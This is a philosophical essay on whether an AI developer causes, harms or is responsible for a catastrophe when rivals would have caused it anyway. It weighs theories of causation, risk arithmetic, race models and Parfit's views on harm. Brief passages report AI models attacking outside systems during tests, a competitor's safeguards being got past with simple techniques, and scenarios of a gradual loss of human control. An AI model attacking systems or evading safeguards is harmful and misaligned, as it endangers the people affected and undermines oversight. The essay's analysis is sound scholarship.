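Beckers objects to the modified definition by altering an example of Halpern and Pearl's. In the original (names added here), a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl shoots. Ann loads the gun, Bob does not shoot, and Carl does. Everyone agrees that Ann's loading did not cause the death. Beckers adds that Carl shoots only if Bob does not. If Ann had not loaded the gun and Bob had pulled the trigger, Carl would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have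 saved him, so the modified definition counts "Ann loaded and Bob did not shoot" as a cause and Ann's loading as part of it, even though nobody fired the gun she loaded.

An AI developer could be in Ann's position. Suppose A publishes a training method that would let B build a lethal system, but B decides not to. C then causes a catastrophe with a system that uses none of A's work. C would have stayed out of the field if B had gone ahead. Under the modified definition, A's publication is part of a cause of that catastrophe.

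Another counterexample, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, involves a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot at the same moment, and each shot is enough to kill. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have, so his act counts as a cause by itself. A follower's act does not count as even part of a cause, because the leader's act alone accounts for the death. This result would benefit a developer that released a system only because a competitor had, even if both systems caused harm at the same moment and either would have been enough for the catastrophe.

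Beckers's alternative, the counterfactual NESS definition, combines the two approaches. An act is a cause if a chain of NESS links leads from it to the outcome, and some alternative act would not have led to the outcome along the same route or any part of it. In the murder, each follower's shot was enough to kill, and holding fire would not have killed anyone, so each shot is a cause. Ann's loading is not, since it could contribute to the death only if Bob shot. The definition also removes the absurd result about stopping. If A stops and B's system causes the catastrophe, the route runs from A's stopping through B's system. If A had gone ahead, A's own system would have caused the catastrophe by a shorter version of that route, so A's stopping is not a cause.

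| Test | Simultaneous case | First-mover case | Threshold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | None | None | None |
| NESS, with causal sufficiency | A, B and C | A | A, B and C |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | A, B and C | A | A, B and C |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | All three jointly; each is part of a cause | A | Each pair jointly; each developer is part of a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | A, B and C | A | A, B and C |

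Beckers also uses the definition in an account of moral responsibility, which he regards as a precondition for blame. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and believed that some alternative would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making them less likely to be its cause. He gives the example of a member of a ten-person firing squad who is sure that the victim will die whatever he does. If only the first of these beliefs counted, every member of the squad could escape responsibility by being sure of this.

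Under Beckers's definition of responsibility, the no-difference argument does not excuse a developer that goes ahead and whose system causes the catastrophe. Even if the developer was certain that its restraint would change nothing, it could have avoided being the cause by stopping. But if it believes that stopping would make the catastrophe more likely, as Anthropic has suggested might happen, the option of stopping does not make it responsible for going on. Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome so that nobody can escape responsibility by making a disaster more likely while making themselves less likely to be its cause. One weakness is that the definition uses the agent's own probabilities, so a company that had persuaded itself, on thin evidence, that its rivals were far more dangerous could escape responsibility too easily.

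### Is a catastrophe in March the same event as one in June?

A defender of the but-for test can answer the first-mover case without any of these definitions. Suppose A's system causes a catastrophe in March and B's would otherwise have caused one in June. The defender argues that these are different events. The March catastrophe would not have happened without A's release but would have happened without B's, so A caused it and B did not.

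We must sometimes count what happened as a different event from what would have happened otherwise. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later without being hanged, but that would have been a different death, and the hanging caused the one he actually died. Lewis imagines someone arguing that nothing ever causes a death because we are all mortal. If a death at any date counted as the same event, that conclusion would follow from the but-for test, and even a murderer would not have caused the victim's death.

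But people don't usually think a slight delay turns an event into a different one. A meeting that starts ten minutes late is still the same meeting. Lewis objected to saying that an event might have been delayed and then insisting, to rescue a theory of causation, that a slight delay would have made it a different event. He preferred a correction by the philosopher L. A. Paul, under which an act is a cause if without it the outcome would have happened later or not at all. On this view, A is a cause of the catastrophe whether or not the March and June catastrophes are the same event.

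The correction helps less in the other two cases. In the simultaneous case, the catastrophe would have come at the same time without A. Lewis extended Paul's idea to cover how an event happens as well as when, so A would be a cause if three systems killed people in a different way than two would have. A could also be a cause in the threshold case if a third contribution made the collapse faster or more complete. But if the extra system didn't change how or when people died, A is still not a cause.

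If affecting the time or manner of an event even slightly is enough to be a cause of it, far too many things become causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner is a cause of the death. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, so it is a cause of the bottle's shattering. In an example by Jonathan Bennett, December rain prevents a forest from burning in January, and it burns in February instead. The rain would be a cause of the February fire. Similarly, a regulator who delayed A's release from January to March would be a cause of the March catastrophe. Paul's original wording excludes the regulator because it covers only acts that make an outcome happen earlier, but both Paul and Lewis came to favour treating delays in the same way. Even the original wording would count an electrician who reconnected A's data centre a day early as a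 cause.

Lewis replied that we may ignore negligible differences, and that where the real cause also made only a small difference, we can compare the sizes of the two differences. This rules out the planet as a cause, and probably the electrician, but not the regulator, whose two-month delay is close in size to the three months by which A brought the catastrophe forward.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett thought that common sense would call the rain a cause of the fire's delay but not of the fire. A developer could borrow this distinction and admit only that it caused the catastrophe to come in March rather than June. That is still a serious charge, but a lesser one than having killed everyone. The NESS and Halpern-Pearl accounts avoid this difficulty because they connect the developer to the deaths through what its system did, whatever the date.

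### Which structure a real catastrophe would have

A true simultaneous case is unlikely. When the leading companies are months apart, the first system able to cause the catastrophe alone would probably do so before the next was ready. A sudden catastrophe from a single system is therefore more likely to resemble the first-mover case. Investigators might be able to identify whose system did the damage from server logs, copies of the model and records of its commands.

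Access records would matter too if two systems had issued the same order. Lewis describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the superior officer. The soldiers advance because of the major. If two AI systems told a power grid to shut down, and its controller obeyed only the account with higher privileges, the other system's command would not have caused the shutdown, just as the sergeant's order did not cause the advance.

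A gradual loss of human control would look more like the threshold case. Governments and businesses might hand over one function after another to systems from several developers, until people could no longer take them back. Judging each developer's responsibility would require evidence of how much its systems controlled and how much control was enough to cause the loss. If all the contributions together only just reached the threshold, each developer would be a but-for cause and could not say that the loss would have happened anyway. A developer would have that excuse only if the others' contributions were enough without its own, which would be difficult to show because control is so hard to measure.

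The but-for test needs changing in the chance case, because without A the catastrophe might or might not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's version for chancy events requires that the chance of the outcome would have been much lower without the act. In the earlier illustration, the chance fell from about 27 percent to 19 percent if A stopped and the others did not respond. It is unclear whether that counts as "much lower." If it does, A is a cause even when B's system does all the damage and A's never misbehaves. Raising a risk can be wrong in itself, but it is different from causing the harm, and only evidence about which system acted can show whether A caused the harm or only raised the risk.

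To show that the catastrophe would have happened anyway, A also needs evidence that B would have finished and released its system, and that the system would have been lethal. That evidence would include B's training schedule, safety tests and board decisions, most of which are confidential. A must also show that B's system did not depend on A's work. Developers publish methods, hire one another's researchers and race to match one another's releases. If B's system relied on a technique that A had published, or B had sped up because A was ahead, the June catastrophe might never have happened had A stayed out of the field. In that case, staying out would have prevented both catastrophes, whereas cancelling the final release would still have left the one in June. A's decision to enter the field could therefore pass the but-for test even though its decision to release the system failed it.

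## How much one developer's restraint can change

Disputes over causation concern a disaster that has already happened, but a developer deciding whether to continue does not yet know whose system, if any, will prove lethal. It has to reason about probabilities, so its excuse depends on the second step of the no-difference argument, the claim that catastrophe is equally likely whether the developer stops or continues.

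### The arithmetic of one withdrawal

In the chance case, suppose that n developers go on, that each has the same probability p of causing the catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. Each avoids causing it with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one developer causes it is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one developer withdraws and the others carry on as before, the probability of catastrophe falls by:

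(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ⁿ = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

One developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by that developer's own risk multiplied by the probability that all its rivals are harmless. This also holds if the developers' risks differ.

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one withdraws, the probability of catastrophe falls from 41.0 percent to 34.4 percent. With ten developers at 30 percent each, one withdrawal lowers it only from 97.2 percent to 96.0 percent. Each of the ten is three times as dangerous as each of the five, but its withdrawal reduces the probability by less than a fifth as much, because another developer will almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway.

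If the risks are independent and rivals don't react, the premise is close to true only when it is almost certain that at least one rival will cause a catastrophe. (It is also close to true when the developer's own risk is almost zero, but that developer has a better defence, which is that its system is safe.) A company that puts the total risk at 20 percent can't use this excuse. If five equally dangerous developers produce that total, each has a risk of about 4.4 percent, and if one withdraws, the total falls by about 3.7 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

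Even the 1.2-point reduction in the grimmer example prevents nearly 100 million deaths in expectation if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

### Failures that developers share

Developers probably would not fail independently, because they read one another's papers, hire from the same pool and train their models in similar ways. A method for keeping models under control might pass every company's tests and then fail at every company once the models become more capable.

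A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability q, present methods fail for everyone, so that any developer that goes on causes the catastrophe. Otherwise the risks are independent, as before. Then:

P = q + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

One developer's withdrawal now lowers the probability by (1 − q)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With five developers, p at 10 percent and q at 30 percent, the reduction is 4.6 percentage points.

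| Illustration | All go on | One withdraws | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, 10% each | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 |
| Five developers, 10% each | 41.0% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Ten developers, 30% each | 97.2% | 96.0% | 1.2 |
| Five developers, 10% each, plus a 30% chance of shared failure | 58.7% | 54.1% | 4.6 |

In the last row, 30 of the 58.7 points would remain whichever single company stopped, since one remaining developer is enough to cause the catastrophe. If nearly all the risk were of this kind, stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. But a developer that argues stopping is pointless because every developer's methods fail has to accept that its own methods fail too, so it can't also claim to make the world safer by building the same dangerous systems more carefully.

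Nobody has a good estimate of q. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, which suggests some common weakness. But safeguards against misuse differ a lot between companies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic was judging a competitor, but the difference is large.

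Misuse also doesn't fit either formula well, because an attacker can choose among models and needs only the least protected one that is capable enough. The value of a developer's restraint therefore depends on how well protected its models are compared with others. An attacker loses little if the best-protected developer withdraws, but has to use a model that is harder to abuse if the worst-protected one does.

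### What a delay is worth

In these formulas, a catastrophe in March and one in June are the same outcome. But a developer's withdrawal could make a difference by delaying the catastrophe, even if it left the probability unchanged. If it postponed the deaths of eight billion people by three months, they would live another two billion years in total. The delay would also postpone any benefits of the technology, such as new medical treatments, but that matters much less if everyone is about to die.

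People can also use the time to prepare. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model became available to malicious users, roughly five months after the announcement. That figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed, and comes from Anthropic's account of its own programme. Anthropic had also built the dangerous model itself, so this is evidence of what defenders can do with a few months, however they get them.

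A delay of a few months may be far more useful once AI systems reach about human ability than it would be today. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy revision, told the podcast host Wiblin in July 2025 that even a few months with such systems could yield "millions of person-years" of work, much of which could go into making later systems safe. But the delay would help only if somebody used it for safety work, and if the most careful company withdraws, its rivals may use those months to make their systems more capable.

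### Why the gap is not the delay

The leading companies are nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model ability, and Google DeepMind's best scored 166. If one of the three had left the field that month, the other two would have kept the frontier almost where it was.

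Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and an Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

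Other tests give different estimates of the gap between open and proprietary models. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the proprietary models of the previous spring. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two other open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One popular index showed hardly any gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi scored 55 at its launch, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53 and behind only one of Anthropic's, at 58.

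If only one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, the delay would depend on the gap between it and its nearest rival, which is weeks at most by these scores. The gap of three or seven months to the open-weight developers would matter only if all three stopped.

The gap can also underestimate how much delay a leader's restraint would cause, because followers learn from leaders. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers then put large resources into the same approach. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's method, but nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have needed if OpenAI had not shown that the approach worked.

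Chinese developers' dependence on American ones is disputed. American companies accuse them of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In a commentary on the Kimi release, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) replies that Moonshot attributes its progress to its own architecture, and that K3.1 Pro appeared even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence of independence, though a model released so soon afterwards could still have benefited from earlier distillation.

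The figure is an imprecise measure even of capability. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap wider.

### Would rivals slow down or speed up?

So far the remaining developers have been assumed to carry on as before. In practice they would react, and Anthropic's warning that stopping alone could make the world less safe is a prediction about that reaction. With five developers at 10 percent each, one withdrawal makes the world less safe if it raises the risk from each of the other four above about 12.3 percent. If the company that withdraws is much safer than the rest, a smaller reaction is enough. If its own risk is 2 percent, for example, an increase of about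 half a percentage point in each rival's risk cancels the benefit.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite reaction. It models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

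Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is that it becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. That costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, so:

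s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

This holds when μ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With μ and e both at 1, the model gives a disaster probability of 80 percent for five teams and 75 percent for four. A withdrawal lowers the risk here because each remaining team is more likely to win without cutting corners and so has more to lose by cutting them. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the probabilities rise to 83.3 percent and 80 percent.

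As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model's assumptions limit how much a real developer can learn from it. Every team has the same attitudes and chooses its level of safety by the same rule, so the model excludes the case of a careful company whose exit would leave the field to less careful ones. A team that leaves takes its capability with it, whereas a real company's engineers could join a rival. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Most importantly, every team believes the danger is real and regards a disaster as the worst result.

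Karnofsky thinks this last assumption is badly wrong. He told Wiblin that too many of the people involved either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and he rejected the common picture of companies that would all like to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these people would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice was much evidence of what others would choose, as it might be if they all reasoned alike.

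He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he acknowledged that this gives him an obvious interest in the conclusion. His prediction also supports the no-difference argument less than it first appears to. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly because fewer people would be working on it. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the result would be bad overall, which implies that safety-minded people at these companies make a difference by staying at them.

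A year later, rival chief executives were talking very differently. On 12 September 2026, after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

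According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups in November. Altman had also said that the company didn't need a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, which weakens the excuse that competition law prevents companies from acting.

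Companies kept releasing models, however. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and in November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on their index, above what the earlier trend predicted. One critic remarked that the American companies had called for brakes while taking turns at the top of the rankings. The charge is a little unfair, since a company may have done most of the work on an October model before September, and Anthropic did delay its next training run. But two months of statements and releases don't show that any company slowed down because another did.

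### Imitation and the race to the top

Amodei's case for staying in the field depends on other companies imitating responsible practices. By a "race to the top" he means showing that such a practice is workable, then letting competition for staff, customers and good publicity push other companies to match it, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks this works best from the lead but still works to some extent from behind, so even on his view a company could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

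The best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies, including these two, that have adopted one since Anthropic did. Laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea. All this probably would not have happened in the same way if nobody had gone first, but governments were also pushing for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they persuaded many of the same companies to promise them.

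A document is easy to copy, though. Anthropic had also hoped that its danger thresholds would create agreement about when companies and governments should act together, but it concedes that this largely failed. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for burdensome measures elsewhere.

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time, citing safety. It may have been imitating Anthropic's restricted release, or it may have had reasons of its own. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge this was the first such case at a Chinese developer. In Anthropic's tests a few weeks later, GLM-5.3's safeguards gave way easily.

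Companies can also imitate a retreat. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new risk reports that came with it. If Anthropic's example leads rivals to strengthen their commitments, as the idea of a race to the top implies, its retreats should have the opposite effect. Comparing rivals' policies before and after February 2026 would be a good test of this.

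A stricter test would be whether rivals adopted expensive or time-consuming practices, such as delaying a model, sooner once Anthropic had. It would help to know whether the companies that compete hardest with Anthropic for recruits adopted them first, since Amodei says the pressure works through recruiting. He is well placed to notice when rivals take an interest in a practice, but they may not go on to adopt it, and outsiders can't see the cases in which nothing happened. Even if Anthropic clearly influenced its rivals, the benefit would have to outweigh the acceleration it causes by competing, which nobody has measured.

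A developer that stops would lose some of this influence. It would have no frontier model to study, and less to offer the recruits whose choices put pressure on other companies. But Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to solve the collective action problem. A report that risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company publishing it went ahead anyway. Williams and Freund also mention that Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that those safeguards are more effective and the cost is comparable. If Anthropic keeps that promise, a rival's precautions can change what Anthropic does.

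### Thresholds, shoppers and developers

The threshold case requires a different calculation because no developer's contribution is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Philosophers have usually discussed this kind of case using examples from shopping. If one customer stops buying chicken, the farm will probably raise as many birds as before, so it is hard to see what the customer has achieved.

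In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan answers the objection that one person's choice changes nothing. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only every twenty-fifth sale triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. In expectation, each purchase therefore adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, the same as if he ordered them singly. With larger crates, a purchase is less likely to trigger an order, but the harm if it does is proportionally greater.

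Mark Budolfson objected in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers expect sales to vary a little from week to week. This slack is likely to absorb a single purchase long before it affects a farm, so the chance of triggering any change may be far lower than Kagan's calculation requires. Kagan takes the average effect of all purchases as the expected effect of one more, and the two can be very different.

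Budolfson is right about that, as the threshold case shows. If all three developers are certain to contribute and any two contributions are enough to cause the catastrophe, each developer supplies a third of the total, but one developer's withdrawal would not change the outcome. A developer is pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on its act given what the others do, only if exactly one of its two rivals contributes. If each rival contributes independently with probability r, the chance that the developer is pivotal is 2r(1 − r). This is 18 percent when r is 90 percent, and still about 2 percent when r is 99 percent.

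A developer with only two rivals can watch them more closely than a shopper can watch millions of other shoppers, so it might become nearly certain that both will contribute. To conclude that its own restraint would change nothing, it would also have to know that two contributions are enough, and nobody knows where the threshold for losing control lies. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to need two contributions or all three. Then even a developer that is certain its rivals will go on has a 50 percent chance of being pivotal.

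A developer also can't rely much on the kind of slack that lets a supply chain absorb the purchase of a single chicken. One purchase is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in sales, but the withdrawal of one of three leading developers would disrupt the whole industry. If its customers, staff and computing power all went to the other two, and their contributions grew to fill the gap, the withdrawal might change nothing. The reason would then be replacement rather than slack, and the developer would have to show that its rivals had room for everything it left behind.

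## Harm and wrongdoing when no single act makes anyone worse off

A developer will rarely be able to prove that its restraint would change nothing, but suppose that one can. Its rivals are certain to release systems that will kill everyone, and its own release would add no deaths and bring none forward. Whether the developer still harms or wrongs anyone by releasing its system depends on what harm is, and on whether an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts.

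### Harm as being made worse off

Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. This is the but-for test applied to well-being, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg point out in *Plural harm* (2023) that the account has trouble with the same cases as that test. In the simultaneous case, the victims would have died at the same moment without A's system, so the account implies that A does not harm them, and neither do B and C.

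In the first-mover case, B harms nobody, because A's system kills everyone first. A harms its victims only by depriving them of some months of life. But if B's system would have killed them more slowly and painfully, so that dying earlier was no worse for them overall, then neither developer has harmed anyone, even though A's system killed everyone.

The account is more useful for deciding what to do than for judging killers. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If somebody else is certain to save the life, he should save the arm, since only that choice leaves anyone better off. But the account gives strange results when the agent would otherwise have done something even worse. In an example that Carlson and colleagues discuss, an angry man chokes a philosopher instead of dismembering him, because of his training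 in anger management. The choking leaves the philosopher better off than he would otherwise have been, so it does not count as harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that released a dangerous model in place of a more dangerous one would have harmed nobody.

Some defenders of the account, notably the philosopher Neil Feit, respond by giving harm a smaller role in ethics. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) rejects this response. If Feit is right, a developer gains little by showing that it harmed nobody, because its act could still be wrong for another reason.

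### Parfit's killers

Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" considers whether an act can be wrong if it makes nobody worse off. In his example, two people, X and Y, shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does. Anyone who thinks that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects must conclude that neither killer acts wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody. On this view, X and Y both act wrongly because they together kill him.

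The principle also covers preemption. Suppose X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit would have lived if both had held back, but not if only one had. In the first-mover case, A is in Y's position and B is in X's, so both act wrongly if both go ahead.

Parfit then changes the story so that Y kills Parfit only because he is already dying from X's poison, and in doing so saves somebody else's life. Parfit thinks Y is now right to kill him, and that X is the real murderer. Parfit would still have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, but the same is true of X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with it. Parfit therefore adds the condition that the people who together harm someone are the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the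 harm. In the new story that group is X alone, since Y would not have killed Parfit if X had not poisoned him.

This condition excuses a developer that only follows another. Suppose A releases its system only because B is releasing one, and B will go ahead whatever A does. If B had held back, A would have too, so B alone is the smallest group, and A is not in it. Parfit's Y at least saved a life, but A would be excused even if it gained only market share. If instead each developer would have stopped had the other stopped, neither is excused, because either could have prevented the catastrophe, and so each harms the victims even on the counterfactual account.

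### Who belongs to the group

In the simultaneous case, if the developers act independently, the smallest group consists of all three, because all three would have had to hold back to prevent the catastrophe. A fourth developer with an equally lethal system would also belong to it.

The threshold case is harder. If all three developers contribute and any two contributions are enough to cause the catastrophe, at least two developers would have had to hold back to prevent it. Any two would have been enough, so there are three smallest groups that could have prevented the catastrophe, and the group of all three developers is not one of them. In general, if n developers contribute and any k contributions are enough, at least n − k + 1 developers would have had to hold back.

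| Developers contributing | Contributions that are enough | Number who would have had to hold back | Smallest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any 1 | 3 | All three together |
| 3 | Any 2 | 2 | 3 different pairs |
| 4 | Any 1 | 4 | All four together |
| 4 | Any 2 | 3 | 4 different trios |
| 4 | Any 3 | 2 | 6 different pairs |

Parfit noticed the difficulty in an imagined rescue, where five people stand on a platform to raise a lift carrying a hundred trapped miners, though four would have been enough. He thinks all five together save the miners. But the rescue would have failed if any two of them had stayed off the platform, so any two count as a smallest group, and he admits that his condition needs an addition.

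When contributions are unequal, who belongs to the group responsible for the harm can depend on how we read Parfit's condition. Suppose four developers all contribute. A's contribution is enough to cause the catastrophe alone, B's is enough only when combined with C's or D's, and C's and D's together are not enough. People would have survived if A and B had held back, or if A, C and D had. On a literal reading of "smallest", the group is A and B, because two is fewer than three, and C and D have done nothing wrong. If "smallest" means only that every member is needed, A, C and D are also such a group, and all four developers are implicated. It is hard to believe that C's guilt depends on which reading we choose.

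Parfit's own solution depends on what people know. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert, and a latecomer arrives with another pint when the cart is full. The latecomer has no reason to add it because he knows that the group is already large enough. Parfit states this rule only for benefits. A matching rule for harm would restore the developers' excuse, because a developer certain that its rivals had already done enough to cause a catastrophe would have no reason to stay out. Under that rule, X would also have no reason not to shoot if he knew that Y was about to. Parfit would need to explain why knowing that an act is superfluous removes the reason to help but not the reason to refrain from killing.

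### Plural harm

Feit's theory of plural harm handles membership better. He keeps the counterfactual account for single events and extends it to several events taken together. Carlson and colleagues restate the theory in two steps:

- Several events together harm a person if the person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and this is not true of any smaller selection from them.
- Any combination of such harmful collections is also harmful.

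In the threshold case, each pair of contributions is harmful by the first rule, so all three together are harmful by the second. In the case of the four unequal developers, all four together harm the victims.

Carlson and colleagues object that combining harms in this way can produce contradictions. Suppose a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him, but taking both also gives him heartburn. Each pill harms him, given that he takes the other, so by Feit's second rule the two together harm him. They also benefit him, because if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache. But the same events cannot leave someone both better and worse off overall.

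Another of their objections applies to the first-mover case. X shoots someone dead, and Y then fires into the corpse. Y's shot would have killed the victim if X had not fired. On Feit's theory, the two shots together harm the victim, even though the victim was already dead when Y fired. Likewise, B would belong to the group that killed everyone even if its system started up after everyone was dead. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Petersson suggests that an act belongs to the harmful set because it has some causal connection to the harm, even if it makes no difference. This would exclude B, but Feit's theory would then need one of the more refined tests of causation as well as a comparison of outcomes.

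Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, raises a more basic doubt about plural harm. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers dislikes it, and both dislike his paper. Each would have rejected it whatever the other did. So if they had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, and he would be no better off. The pair of rejections therefore makes no more difference than either rejection alone. Petersson concludes that we should keep the idea that harm makes a difference and give up plural harm.

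He is right that a world in which no developer releases its system may differ much more from the actual world than one in which two of the three release theirs. A defender of plural harm can still compare the catastrophe with what the developers could jointly have done, but that comparison depends on what we may reasonably expect of them and no longer measures the difference that anything made.

Plural harm also requires at least two actual acts. Suppose A causes a catastrophe, and B has built nothing but would have started at once and caused the same catastrophe if A had stayed out. Only A has acted, and the victims would have been no better off if it had not. No act or set of acts harms them under Feit's theory or Parfit's principle, so we can't use either to rebut a developer's defense that another would have caused the catastrophe in its place.

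### Does a group's wrong pass to its members?

The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that the morality of an act depends on the difference it makes, and in *Group Morality* (1987) he applies this to groups as well as individuals. Two people together can have an alternative that neither has alone, such as a world in which nobody shoots. What they do together can therefore be wrong even if neither acts wrongly. Jackson says that in such cases, unlike in natural misfortunes such as floods, "something wrong is *done*" (quoted in Dietz, *What We Together Ought to Do*, 2016).

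Dietz thinks Parfit's principle depends on the idea that people can do wrong together. Suppose your body makes too much of some chemical, which causes you pain, and I offer you food containing more of it. The food makes the pain no worse, because your body already makes more than enough. My offer and your body's chemistry together produce the pain, but I have hardly wronged you. If X does wrong the victim by shooting alongside Y, Dietz argues, that is because X and Y together do something wrong.

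Dietz denies that if a group ought to do something, each member ought to do its part. If two people ought to paint a house and one abandons the job, it is pointless for the other to go on mixing the paint. Doing one's part alone can also be disastrous. Suppose it would be best if A and B both stopped but worst if only one did, which is how Anthropic described the danger of pausing alone. If B will continue regardless, a rule that A must do its part would lead to the worst result.

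Dietz concludes that members of a group have a reason to do their part only if the others will do theirs. The philosopher Christopher Woodard thinks some reason remains even when the others refuse. Dietz replies that this is plausible when a member's part is to refrain from killing, but that members already have a separate reason not to kill. On Dietz's view, if three developers are each determined to continue, they would together act wrongly by continuing, but the wrongness of their joint action would give none of them a reason to stop.

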